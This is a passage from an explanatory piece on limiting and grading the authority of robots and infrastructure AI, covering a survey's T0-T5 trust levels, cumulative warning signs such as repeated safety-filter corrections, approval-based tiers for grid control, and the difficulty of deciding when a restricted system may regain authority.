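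Other restrictions in the survey include a smaller workspace, continuous human supervision and a ban on skills that rely on a suspect sensor. The survey also lists warning signs that build up over time, such as repeated replanning, declining grasp quality and frequent corrections by a safety filter. A guard that reacted to these signs would have a memory of past events, which ordinary filters and switches lack. For example, it could restrict a robot after its tenth correction in a minute, even if each correction had succeeded.

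The survey grades robots from T0 to T5 by how strong a claim of trustworthiness the evidence supports. At T3, a robot can complete a whole task within validated conditions, but may need timely help from a person. At T4, it must handle a defined set of failures without immediate help, choosing among replanning, degraded operation, putting down its load, retreating and stopping. The levels organise evidence and are not a certification scheme. The survey does not show that a robot with more modes has fewer accidents.

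Sharma and Pursiainen propose a different kind of grading for critical infrastructure, based on what people must approve. An AI could balance loads on an electricity grid without approval, because people can't respond in milliseconds, but it would need approval to reconnect customers after a failure. In a crisis, people would set the goals and limits within which it acts. A system could switch between these arrangements or use several at once for different functions. Requiring approval resembles the reduced modes proposed for software agents. It is easier to enforce than a judgement about driving, but it works only if waiting for a response doesn't endanger the grid.

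The proposals are least developed on how an AI should regain authority. Under the survey's proposal, a robot could resume only after the problem is resolved and its authority has been renewed, with a limit on repeated automatic attempts. But good behaviour under restriction is weak evidence of good behaviour without it. A car that drives for 100 hours at 30 kilometres an hour without an incident has not shown that it can detect a stationary lorry early enough to stop when travelling at 100 kilometres an hour.
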